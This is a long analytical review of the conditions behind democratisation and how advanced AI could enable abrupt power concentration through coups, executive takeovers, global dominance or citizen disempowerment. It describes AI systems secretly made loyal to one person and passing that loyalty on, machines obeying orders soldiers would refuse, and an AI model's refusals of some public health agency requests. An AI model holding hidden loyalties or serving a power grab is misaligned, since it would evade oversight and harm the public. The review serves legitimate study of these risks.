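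The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences objects that Treisman's idea of a mistake is extremely broad, since it includes decisions that looked reasonable given the information rulers had. It also objects to how he treats cases, as many as 49% of the total, in which one autocratic elite replaced another before democracy arrived. Treisman does not count these as deliberate democratisation by the original rulers, but the new rulers might have chosen democracy for the reasons Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

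A more serious limitation is that Treisman studied only countries that democratised. If three quarters of the autocrats who stayed in power had made similar mistakes, those mistakes would not explain why the others fell. Treisman acknowledges this and makes no general causal claim. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that a transition reflects anyone's plan.

Dictators' mistakes probably explain when a dictatorship falls better than they explain what replaces it. Pinochet's mistake of holding a referendum led to democracy because Chile had organised opposition parties that could win the vote and other generals who would not help him ignore the result. In a country without either, the same referendum might have changed nothing.

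### Oil and taxes

Where a government gets its money affects whether anyone can constrain its ruler. A rentier state relies on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its people's work. Its ruler has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to pay the police, create government jobs and buy off critics. Acemoglu and Robinson also suggest that because taxing natural resources does relatively little economic damage, voters would tax them heavily, and these taxes would give wealthy owners more reason to overthrow a democracy.

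In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross reported that oil-producing countries were about 50% more likely than others to be autocracies. This simple comparison does not account for the ways many oil producers differ from other countries in religion, region and history. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

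That reply is plausible, because oil gives a ruler little independence if most of the profit goes abroad. The evidence suggests that oil does more to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Still, Svolik found that resource-rich democracies face more takeovers by elected leaders.

### Civil society, courts and parties

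Promises to share power are easier to believe if someone can punish the ruler for breaking them. Unions, churches, professional bodies and campaign groups can organise strikes and protests. Courts can protect opponents from arrest, and established parties can turn discontent into votes and seats. A would-be autocrat who expects them all to resist may never try to rule alone.

In the 1990s, Slovak Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar used state television against his opponents, harassed independent media and defied the constitutional court. Before the 1998 election, opposition parties agreed to work together, while civic groups mobilised young voters, monitored the media and recruited volunteer poll watchers. The opposition won almost 60% of the vote. Civil society had been fairly weak and the party system was new, so even modest organisations can make a difference when they cooperate.

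This seems to be part of a wider pattern in V-Dem's data. Sophia and Arslan, summarising a book based on the data, report that an active civil society is associated with both moves towards democracy and the survival of democracies. The rule of law and well-organised parties are mainly associated with survival.

The best estimates of effect size come from an analysis of 204 periods of democracy between 1900 and 2010, 83 of which ended in breakdown. Countries whose civil society was one standard deviation more active, a substantial but not extreme difference, had a 68% lower risk of breakdown. Countries whose parties were better organised by a similar margin had a 45% lower risk. For comparison, countries with an income of $4,000 per head had a 49% lower risk than those with $2,000.

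When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in V-Dem's expert ratings, the estimated reduction in risk fell only slightly for civil society, to 63%, but fell to 14% for parties. For a democracy whose yearly risk would otherwise be 4%, the adjusted figures imply about 1.5% with the more active civil society and 3.4% with the better-organised parties.

Other work also suggests that parties matter less. *Political Institutions and Democracy*, a chapter in the book that Sophia and Arslan summarise, found strong evidence that state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions) matters, but mixed or no evidence that features of the party system do.

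Even the civil society result may not be fully causal. Civil society changed little within most democracies, so the estimate mainly compares countries that differed from the start. Something else about those countries might explain both their active citizens and their stable politics. The analysis also found no clear evidence that civil society protects against breakdown through civil war, when organisations may take sides and help mobilise fighters.

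The same analysis tested whether active citizens endanger democracy where parties are too weak to channel their demands, and found no general sign that they do. Some scholars have worried about this, and several historians have argued that it happened in Germany before 1933.

Courts are the hardest of these protections to assess. A court that can rule against the government helps keep elections fair, but governments also tend to obey courts more when they face fair elections. Legal limits can also exist in autocracies, where predictable procedures may give a reform movement some protection without causing democratisation by themselves. None of the work reviewed here estimates the effect of courts separately.

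### The conditions compared

No theory yet explains how all these influences work together, according to a 2023 discussion of V-Dem's findings in Democracy and Autocracy, a newsletter for political scientists. The ratings below are therefore broad judgements, and adding them up would not produce a valid probability. For completeness, the table includes income and outside pressure, and it separates the cost of repression from the threat of revolt.

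| Condition | Mechanism | Strength of evidence | Predicts transition, survival or both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of mass revolt | Insecure rulers may lose less by conceding | Moderate for unrest leading to reform, weak for the vote as a binding promise | Transition |
| Costly or unreliable repression | Force becomes a worse option than sharing power | Moderate | Transition |
| Economic equality | Democracy costs the rich less in taxes | Mixed | Survival more than transition |
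| Movable wealth | Voters limit taxes to stop the rich moving money abroad | Limited | Both, in theory |
| Property owners outside the ruling group | They want protection from the state | Mixed | Transition |
| Need for a mass army | Rulers offer rights in exchange for service | Weak | Transition |
| Balance between rival groups | No group can win outright, so elections cost less than fighting | Moderate | Transition, and perhaps survival |
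| Rulers with a safe way out | Officers can keep their careers after leaving office | Moderate | Transition, but with a risk of later coups |
| Rulers' mistakes | Errors split the ruling group or strengthen its opponents | Common before transitions, but untested against autocracies that survived | Transition, especially its timing |
| Little dependence on oil | Rulers must bargain with taxpayers | Moderate but disputed | Transition more than survival |
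| Active civil society | Citizens can organise against a ruler who breaks the rules | Fairly strong | Both |
| Independent courts | Opponents can compete without fear of arrest | Moderate, but hard to separate from democracy itself | Mainly survival |
| Organised parties | Opponents can win elections and check the government | Mixed | Survival |
| Capable state | Officials can enforce laws and run fair elections | Fairly strong | Survival |
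| Higher income | Unclear | Strong association, uncertain cause | Mainly survival |
| Democratic neighbours and outside pressure | Foreign governments reward elections and punish takeovers | Moderate, and strongest after the Cold War | Both |

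## How could AI shift power abruptly, and which past cases resemble each route?

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, administer and pay taxes, and those people could sometimes refuse. Advanced AI could do much of this work instead. A small group could use it to seize a state, an elected leader to escape the limits of office, or one country to dominate the rest. AI could also wreck an autocracy's economy or help defeat its army. Or it could replace so much human labour that citizens lost their influence without anyone seizing power.

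### A small group seizes a state

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of the many people coups have needed in the past. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen even in an old democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

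Coups are very rare in old democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter would have to win over many of them, and any one of them might reveal the plot. Machines that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. They could make up only part of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power when other units did not intervene.

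Forethought describes three ways a small group could gain this kind of advantage. A government might openly deploy AI that puts its leader's orders above the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to one person, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the ones they help build. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that far outperforms everyone else's at strategy, weapons research and hacking. Sole access would also make secret loyalties harder to detect, because the auditors would have weaker AI than the people they were checking.

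The argument assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, that a few people control the best systems, and that nobody else can notice and stop them in time. In some versions, the skills include controlling robots that can replace soldiers.

The last premise is the easiest to doubt. A company has no army, and a government with police and intelligence services would probably notice if the company started to build one. Until armed forces deploy large numbers of autonomous weapons, a company's leaders would also have little to hijack. Forethought replies that competition between great powers could push armies into deploying such weapons too early, with poor safeguards. That is plausible, but the danger then depends on decisions that governments have not yet made. The objection is much weaker for a president or a general, who already commands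 troops.

Ordinary coups are the obvious comparison for a seizure of power using AI. In Albrecht and colleagues' terms, a defence minister who tried this would be an insider and the head of an AI company would usually be an outsider, and insiders have succeeded far more often. But few past coups took place in countries as rich as those now leading in AI. The aftermath could differ even more, because a new military ruler usually depends on fellow officers, who may fall out or prefer to return to barracks, whereas a ruler with obedient machines could do without allies.

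### An elected leader escapes the limits of office

A president or prime minister already has lawful authority over the army, the police and the civil service. Thousands of officials help limit that authority day to day because they can refuse an illegal order, delay it or tell a journalist.

Forethought imagines a popular president who orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch and insists that they prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and AI replaces them. The courts, under pressure, allow it, and the changes look like a coup only once it is too late to reverse them.

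For this to work, AI has to be good enough to replace the officials who would otherwise resist, and the leader has to get it installed in their place. Courts, legislatures and voters also have to react too slowly. That seems likely if AI is advancing quickly, because a court case can take months or years and a national election may be years away. Fear of what a successor would do with such powerful systems might also give a leader a new reason to stay in office.

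But an elected leader in an old democracy shares power with legislatures that control budgets, regional governments that have their own police, and private companies that build the AI. Opposition parties, journalists and judges could also use AI to trace what the government is doing and challenge it faster. Replacing a civil service is slow, which would give opponents time to organise.

Takeovers by elected leaders, including self-coups, closely resemble this route, since in both a leader starts in office and uses mostly the same methods. The main difference is speed. Orbán and Erdoğan took years to weaken the limits on their power, and AI might shorten that to months. The other difference is that machines might follow orders that soldiers would resist. If machines had been ordered to keep South Korean lawmakers out of parliament in 2024, the lawmakers might not have got in to vote down martial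 law.

### One country outgrows its rivals

Once AI can do AI research, each improvement could help produce the next, and whoever built such AI first could pull far ahead. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how a country or company might then "outgrow the world". If it kept its monopoly on the best AI and grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would end up with nearly all the world's resources.

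No country now earns more than about a quarter of world income. If a country with exactly a quarter grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would pass half of world income after about five years and reach 99% after about 25. To reach half within two years, it would have to grow by about 78% a year. A sudden shift in the world balance of power is therefore more likely to come from weapons than from economic growth, at least at first.

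The argument depends on the feedback loop being strong, on rivals being unable to copy or steal what the leader has learned, and on better AI turning quickly into military or economic power. Hadshar accepts that the loop might never start, or might stop soon enough for others to catch up.

Rivals would also have time to react, and some have nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had by far the largest economy, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The United States had few bombs in those years, so a larger lead might have mattered more. Still, this is the best historical example of a state suddenly outmatching its rivals, and the United States did not come to dominate them.

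If a country used its lead to overthrow foreign governments, the nearest precedents would be the regime changes that Monten and Downes studied. Interveners have often failed because their publics lost patience or because they had too few people to police and administer a foreign country. AI could solve both problems at little expense, which would make control easier without making pluralism more likely. A dominant country might also use threats to get its way and leave foreign rulers in place. A country could dominate others whether or not its own citizens could still vote out their government.

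### An autocracy loses its footing

AI could also end autocracies. Houle and colleagues found that economic crises were the main cause of their collapse. An autocracy that depends on cheap manufacturing or on taxes from foreign call centres could lose much of its income if machines took over the work. Defeat by a neighbour with better drones could also discredit an autocracy, as losing the Falklands War discredited Argentina's junta.

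This argument combines a fairly well-supported finding about the past with two guesses about AI. The first is that the shock would be large enough and would hit autocracies with few reserves. The second, that the ruler could not use AI to survive it, looks doubtful because cheap surveillance and censorship would help a government find and silence opponents just as it was losing support. Forethought lists both among the ways in which loyal AI could increase a state's power. A ruler would not need to develop the technology if a friendly foreign power would sell it.

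The collapse of communism in 1989–91 is a useful comparison because a common shock hit many similar regimes at once. It is much less useful for judging what would follow, because an AI shock might also hit neighboring democracies and leave them less able to support other countries' transitions.

### Citizens lose their leverage

Even governments that don't care about their people have reasons to look after them. Healthy, educated workers produce more and pay more tax, and angry ones strike or rebel. If AI did nearly all the work, those reasons would weaken. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and argue that it could happen without anyone planning it. Companies, governments and cultural institutions would each replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, and each change would make the others easier. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the result the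 "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse that many political scientists see in oil states.

AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to avoid a crackdown. Suppose a government takes in 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's work. A crackdown that halved this work would cost the government 40. If AI companies paid 80 and workers only 20, the same crackdown would cost it 10.

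The thesis assumes that AI will replace people rather than make them more productive, that the income will go to a few owners or to the state, and that governments serve citizens largely because they need them. The last assumption is too strong. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. People who had lost their economic leverage could still vote to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds.

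Hadshar warns that elections might continue but come too rarely to influence fast-moving events, while lobbying and misinformation distort the results. That would weaken voters, but it is far from showing that they would lose all influence. Pensioners also benefit from institutions that working people help to defend, and nobody knows how well those institutions would hold up if hardly anyone worked.

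Rentier states are the closest precedent for a state that runs on AI. Several of the countries now leading in AI are established democracies, so they may resemble Norway, which stayed democratic after it found oil, more than Saudi Arabia. But even oil states need people as soldiers, police and officials, whereas a state that ran on AI might need very few.

This change would be slow, and perhaps no one could say when it had happened. It matters for abrupt transitions because it could come first and make them harder to resist. A general strike, for example, would do much less to stop a coup in a country where few people had jobs.

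### How good are the matches?

The historical cases resemble these routes more in how power shifts than in what follows. Elected takeovers are the best match. Rentier states partly match a process that has not yet happened anywhere.

| Route | Nearest historical class | Past example | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes a state | Coups | Egypt, 1952 | The new ruler would need few allies |
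| An elected leader escapes the limits of office | Takeovers by elected leaders, including self-coups | Hungary after 2010, Tunisia in 2021 | AI could act faster and replace officials who refuse |
| One country outgrows its rivals | Regime change by foreign force | Iraq, 2003 | Occupation would take fewer people, and threats might be enough |
| An autocracy loses its footing | Breakdown after economic crisis, defeat or loss of a protector | Eastern Europe, 1989 | The ruler would have better surveillance, and democracies might be in trouble too |
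| Citizens lose their leverage | Rentier states | Oil-rich autocracies, with Norway as an exception | Oil states still need soldiers and officials |

### How concentrated is AI in late 2026?

Both an AI-enabled coup and domination by one country become more likely if one actor has much better AI than everyone else. In an April 2025 report, Forethought expected the number of leading AI developers to shrink because of rising costs, the automation of AI research and pressure on governments to centralise. At the time, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known benchmark of difficult science questions.

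The same three companies lead now, and none has pulled far ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place and that Google's best model scored 166. By 11 November, Anthropic led OpenAI by 174 to 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic was then eight points above Google's October score, a gap that Epoch AI equates, on average, with about four months of progress. This is evidence against a single winning company, at least for now.

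Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also evidence against a single winner. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

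The lag is longer for hacking, one of the skills that would matter most in a seizure of power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. Even so, a model six months behind can be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity broke into six recent versions of Firefox at a cost of about $1,000 each. Dangerous abilities seem to spread within months, which makes exclusive access hard to keep but also gives those abilities to more attackers.

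All these lags compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between an insider at one of them and an outsider with a downloaded model is larger than three months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. An outsider also needs chips, because a downloaded model can do far less work on a few machines than on a hundred thousand.

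### Chips and countries

Computing capacity is much more concentrated than model quality, and it favours the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, also gives a ratio of seven to one, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine to one.

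The gap will be hard to close. One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, and will probably stay far behind it until at least 2028 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates from the number and performance of each company's chips that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as its American rival Nvidia.

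Parrack argues that a lead in chips matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and later more AI workers and perhaps soldiers, so the advantage should become more valuable as AI improves. This is the clearest sign that a single country could become dominant.

Several competing companies share the American total, so the American advantage in chips doesn't point to a single dominant company. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. But if five American companies each had an equal share of a nine-to-one advantage, each would still have 1.8 times as many chips as all of China. The advantage in chips has also not yet produced a very long lead in models. Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months, and on Raschka's measure the best Chinese open-weight model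 is closer than that.

### The pace of progress

The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

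At that pace, a model three months behind the leader would have a time horizon a little over half as long, and one six or seven months behind would have a horizon between a quarter and a third as long. These are real handicaps, but they would hardly let one company overpower a country. If horizons doubled every month instead, a model three months behind would have an eighth of the leader's horizon.

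There are signs that AI progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Governments that rely on published reports may not know when a company has pulled ahead.

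The doubling time looks solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is less clear whether the tests reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A lead on benchmarks may therefore turn into practical power more slowly than the charts suggest.

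Faster progress would favour a single winner only if followers failed to speed up too. So far they have kept up. At launch, the major open-weight models that Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind, and the newest Chinese one had the shortest lag. Followers could fall further behind if American export controls work as intended. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the controls could help widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. The gap could also grow if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, because competitors would have less to learn from.

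## Would the conditions that favoured pluralism survive advanced AI?

Rulers have mostly shared power when keeping all of it looked impossible or harmful to their own interests. Workers could strike, soldiers could disobey, rivals could fight back and foreign governments could cut off aid. Advanced AI might weaken several of these constraints at once. No state runs on AI yet, so the evidence consists of a few early cases and arguments about how each constraint works.

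After reviewing the literature on why democracies arose and lasted, von Knebel (2026) concludes that large-scale automation would remove much of what made democracy useful to elites. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib instead expect elections, taxes and the separation of powers to correct most of the problems AI creates, much as these institutions did after the Industrial Revolution.

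Neither von Knebel nor Goldstein and Salib fully answer the question. Von Knebel excludes revolutions and considers only transitions that rulers led or helped bring about, partly because these have tended to last longer. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, although popular mobilisation preceded most of the democratisations that Treisman studied. Goldstein and Salib mostly ask whether democracy would still be good for a society with advanced AI, but the people in power might abandon democracy even if it were still good for society.

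### Workers and taxpayers

Industrial states came to depend on educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power and gave rulers a reason to pay for schools. Von Knebel expects automation to reduce this dependence. Countries still compete fiercely for AI engineers, but that gives bargaining power mainly to a small group of specialists.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work will become worthless. Even if AI did every job better, its supply would be limited, and its owners would save it for the most valuable tasks. Suppose an hour of AI time could produce either research worth $1,000 or a week's bookkeeping. A company would gain by paying a person less than $1,000 a week to do the books. But wages could fall if AI ran out of valuable work, or if people and machines competed for the same scarce energy and land.

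Good wages would not necessarily give workers political leverage. If people produced a tenth of a country's output, a general strike would cut output by about a tenth, and a government could probably survive that. The exception would be work that the machines depend on, such as repairing power lines, where even a small union could stop all production.

Pessimists argue that a government that lived on taxes from AI would resemble a rentier state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their work. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison, pointing out that Hazem Beblawi, the economist whose account the pessimists rely on, reserved the term for states that live on income from abroad. If citizens owned the AI, the government would still need their cooperation, because they could refuse to pay taxes or shut down production.

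Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi's definition, but it matters more whether a government could take the income without the owners' consent. It is hard to force millions of people to work well, whereas a government that seized a data centre would need only enough engineers to keep the machines running. Goldstein and Salib themselves argue that if one company owned all the AI, voters could easily expropriate it. An autocrat could do the same, so the owners' threat to withhold taxes may give them little leverage.

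Who owns advanced AI therefore matters a great deal. A government that owned the only advanced AI would be much like an oil state. If many people owned cheap models instead, the government would depend on them. Goldstein and Salib add that redistribution would spread ownership further, because people with more income can buy more assets. That could protect a country where voters still set the taxes, but it is unlikely to help one where they don't.

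### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Von Knebel argues that rulers gave citizens the vote partly to raise mass armies, and that drones would remove this motive. The historical evidence for the motive is weak. Automating an army would damage pluralism more by removing people who might disobey orders, as the police in Belgrade did in 2000.

AI systems can also refuse, because developers train them to turn down some requests, but governments may not want them to. The US military sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A government can have an innocent reason for wanting fewer refusals, which is that they can obstruct lawful work. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, turned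 down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But software that almost never refuses would also carry out unlawful orders.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can try to refuse certain military uses of its model. In July 2025 the Pentagon took on four AI suppliers: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, and said AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

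The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the following undisputed facts. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that they would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

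Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under different laws, with opposite results. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation by the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

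The government's position has democratic merit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Anthropic, unlike the president, is not elected, and a company's veto over an army would itself be a worrying concentration of power.

But the Pentagon could have protected that principle by changing suppliers, which the California court agreed it was free to do. The supply-chain label went much further. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in the California case that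 Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so under the judges' reasoning a government could exclude almost any AI company it distrusted. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported.

The dispute suggests that an AI supplier's refusal is a weaker check on power than a soldier's disobedience. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude. It was also easy to replace. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic refused months in advance, which gave the Pentagon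 time to find other suppliers, whereas soldiers who disobey during a coup leave the plotters no time to replace them.

Anthropic's refusal still put the Pentagon's demands on the public record and gave a court the chance to rule on the government's response. The company may also have kept some leverage over future models. In August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, despite calling it a threat to national security.

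### Divisions at the top

Autocracies often fall when generals, officials or party leaders turn on the ruler. If AI lets a ruler rely on fewer of these people, fewer will be in a position to do so. AI could also make coups less likely by giving autocrats a military advantage, as von Knebel argues.

Selectorate theory, which Goldstein and Salib use to defend democracy, assumes that leaders spend money to keep the people whose support they need. The best way to spend it depends on how many people that is. If a leader has $1 billion to spend and needs 1,000 supporters, each can have $1 million. If the leader needs 50 million voters, the same money comes to $20 each, so roads or schools are a better way to win them over. Goldstein and Salib conclude that elected leaders will still have good reason to provide public goods in a world of advanced AI.

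That follows only if leaders still need to win elections. AI that replaced officers and officials would reduce the number of people a ruler needs to hold power by force. By the same theory, the ruler would then have more reason to enrich a few friends and less reason to serve the public.

A new elite could also be divided, because people would still have to build the models, make the chips and guard the data centres. During the Anthropic dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another. But going to court is much safer than defying a dictator. The heads of AI companies might also find it harder than military officers to abandon a dictator, because officers can often return to barracks, while an executive who had helped a ruler seize power might lose everything if that ruler fell.

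### Crowds under surveillance

Von Knebel argues that AI surveillance may make revolts, and even peaceful protests, easier and cheaper to prevent. Some of the best evidence on this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of political unrest there between 2014 and 2020 with local police and security agencies' contracts for facial-recognition AI. Unrest led to more purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) was one standard deviation higher, its agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

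Places that expect unrest buy more police AI, which makes it harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using weather, which affects how likely unrest is but is outside officials' control. They compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in prefectures with more and less police AI. When weather was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations in prefectures with an average amount of police AI, and by about 0.69 in those with one standard deviation more AI, a reduction of about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

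Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits took desk jobs. This is early evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for repression.

The main result is plausible but imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in some versions of the analysis and only at the 10% level in others. Prefectures that bought more AI may also have differed in other ways, because the purchases were not random, even though the weather was. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest. This makes good local government a less likely explanation for the main result, though the difference between the two estimates could still be due to chance.

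Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. None came close to toppling the regime, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. But their data predate AI that can read millions of private messages and pick out likely organisers, so today's systems may be more effective.

AI could also help protesters translate messages, plan routes or document abuses. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will spread to non-state groups within two decades, which would give rulers a new reason to fear their people. But this is little reason to expect pluralism, because armed revolutions have led to autocracies, and the uprisings with a better record relied on large unarmed crowds, which surveillance threatens most.

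### Rivals at home and pressure from abroad

Power-sharing can last when no side can beat the others, but AI could make such a balance temporary. In the earlier example of two equally strong groups, fighting is worth 30 to each group and an election is worth 50, so both prefer the election. If one group expects better AI to give it a 90% chance of winning a war next year, fighting will then be worth 54 to it, more than the election, so it will have a reason to break the agreement. The other group can foresee this, and because fighting next year will be worth only 6 to it, it may attack now while the odds are even.

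The leading AI companies are so closely matched that such a jump looks unlikely soon. But they compete for customers and do not command armies, so an even race between them differs from the military balance that ended El Salvador's civil war.

Goldstein and Salib make a broader argument against permanent domination. The best-known account of how AI could lock in one set of values for ever assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which no institution in history has had. They also see no reason why the many groups in a democracy would agree to create such an institution. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon control the whole world, but it is less reassuring about individual countries, because many rulers have dominated their own.

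Foreign governments might also lose influence, because a regime that can buy surveillance tools from another autocracy has less to fear from Western disapproval. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest. This suggests that repression in China helped create products that companies could export.

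Von Knebel also expects democracies to lose some of the advantages that made them worth imitating. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might let a modern autocrat process enough. Goldstein and Salib reply that much of this information exists only in the choices people make when they face real prices, so a planner could not collect it in advance. They may well be right about central planning, but China shows that an autocracy can use markets too.

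Dependence on foreign AI could strengthen outside pressure in some places. A country that rented most of its computing power from the United States would be more exposed to American pressure than one that received a little aid. The United States would still have to be willing to use that influence to promote democracy, which is less certain now that its own democracy is in decline.

### Courts, parties and elections

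Most of the countries leading in AI, apart from China, already have elections, opposition parties and courts that sometimes rule against the government. A would-be autocrat in these countries has to overcome these institutions, which an existing autocrat only has to prevent from forming.

Goldstein and Salib think elections become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict, because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which AI policy is best. This is a strong argument as long as the next election comes in time and the losers leave office.

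Slowness is the main weakness of courts as well. The California court took six months to rule that Anthropic's punishment was illegal, and by then the Pentagon was already replacing Claude. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the dangers of interfering with military supplies during an active conflict. Governments are likely to make that argument often if AI becomes central to defence.

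Rapid growth from AI could help by making a democratic government popular, though perhaps only before democracy starts to decline. Von Knebel cites evidence that economic development makes democracies less likely to start declining but gives them no extra protection once they do.

Giving AI systems the vote could also undermine voting itself. Goldstein and Salib note that anyone could then create large numbers of loyal voters, so the election could go to whoever bought the most computing power. They suggest excluding AI that serves a particular person, or capping the share of votes that AI can cast. For now, countries can easily avoid the problem by not letting AI vote.

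### Would rulers still need to make a binding promise?

Acemoglu and Robinson explain democracy as a way for elites to make a believable promise to share their income with people who might otherwise revolt. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special reason to share if revolt became hopeless, but they doubt that revolt will become hopeless.

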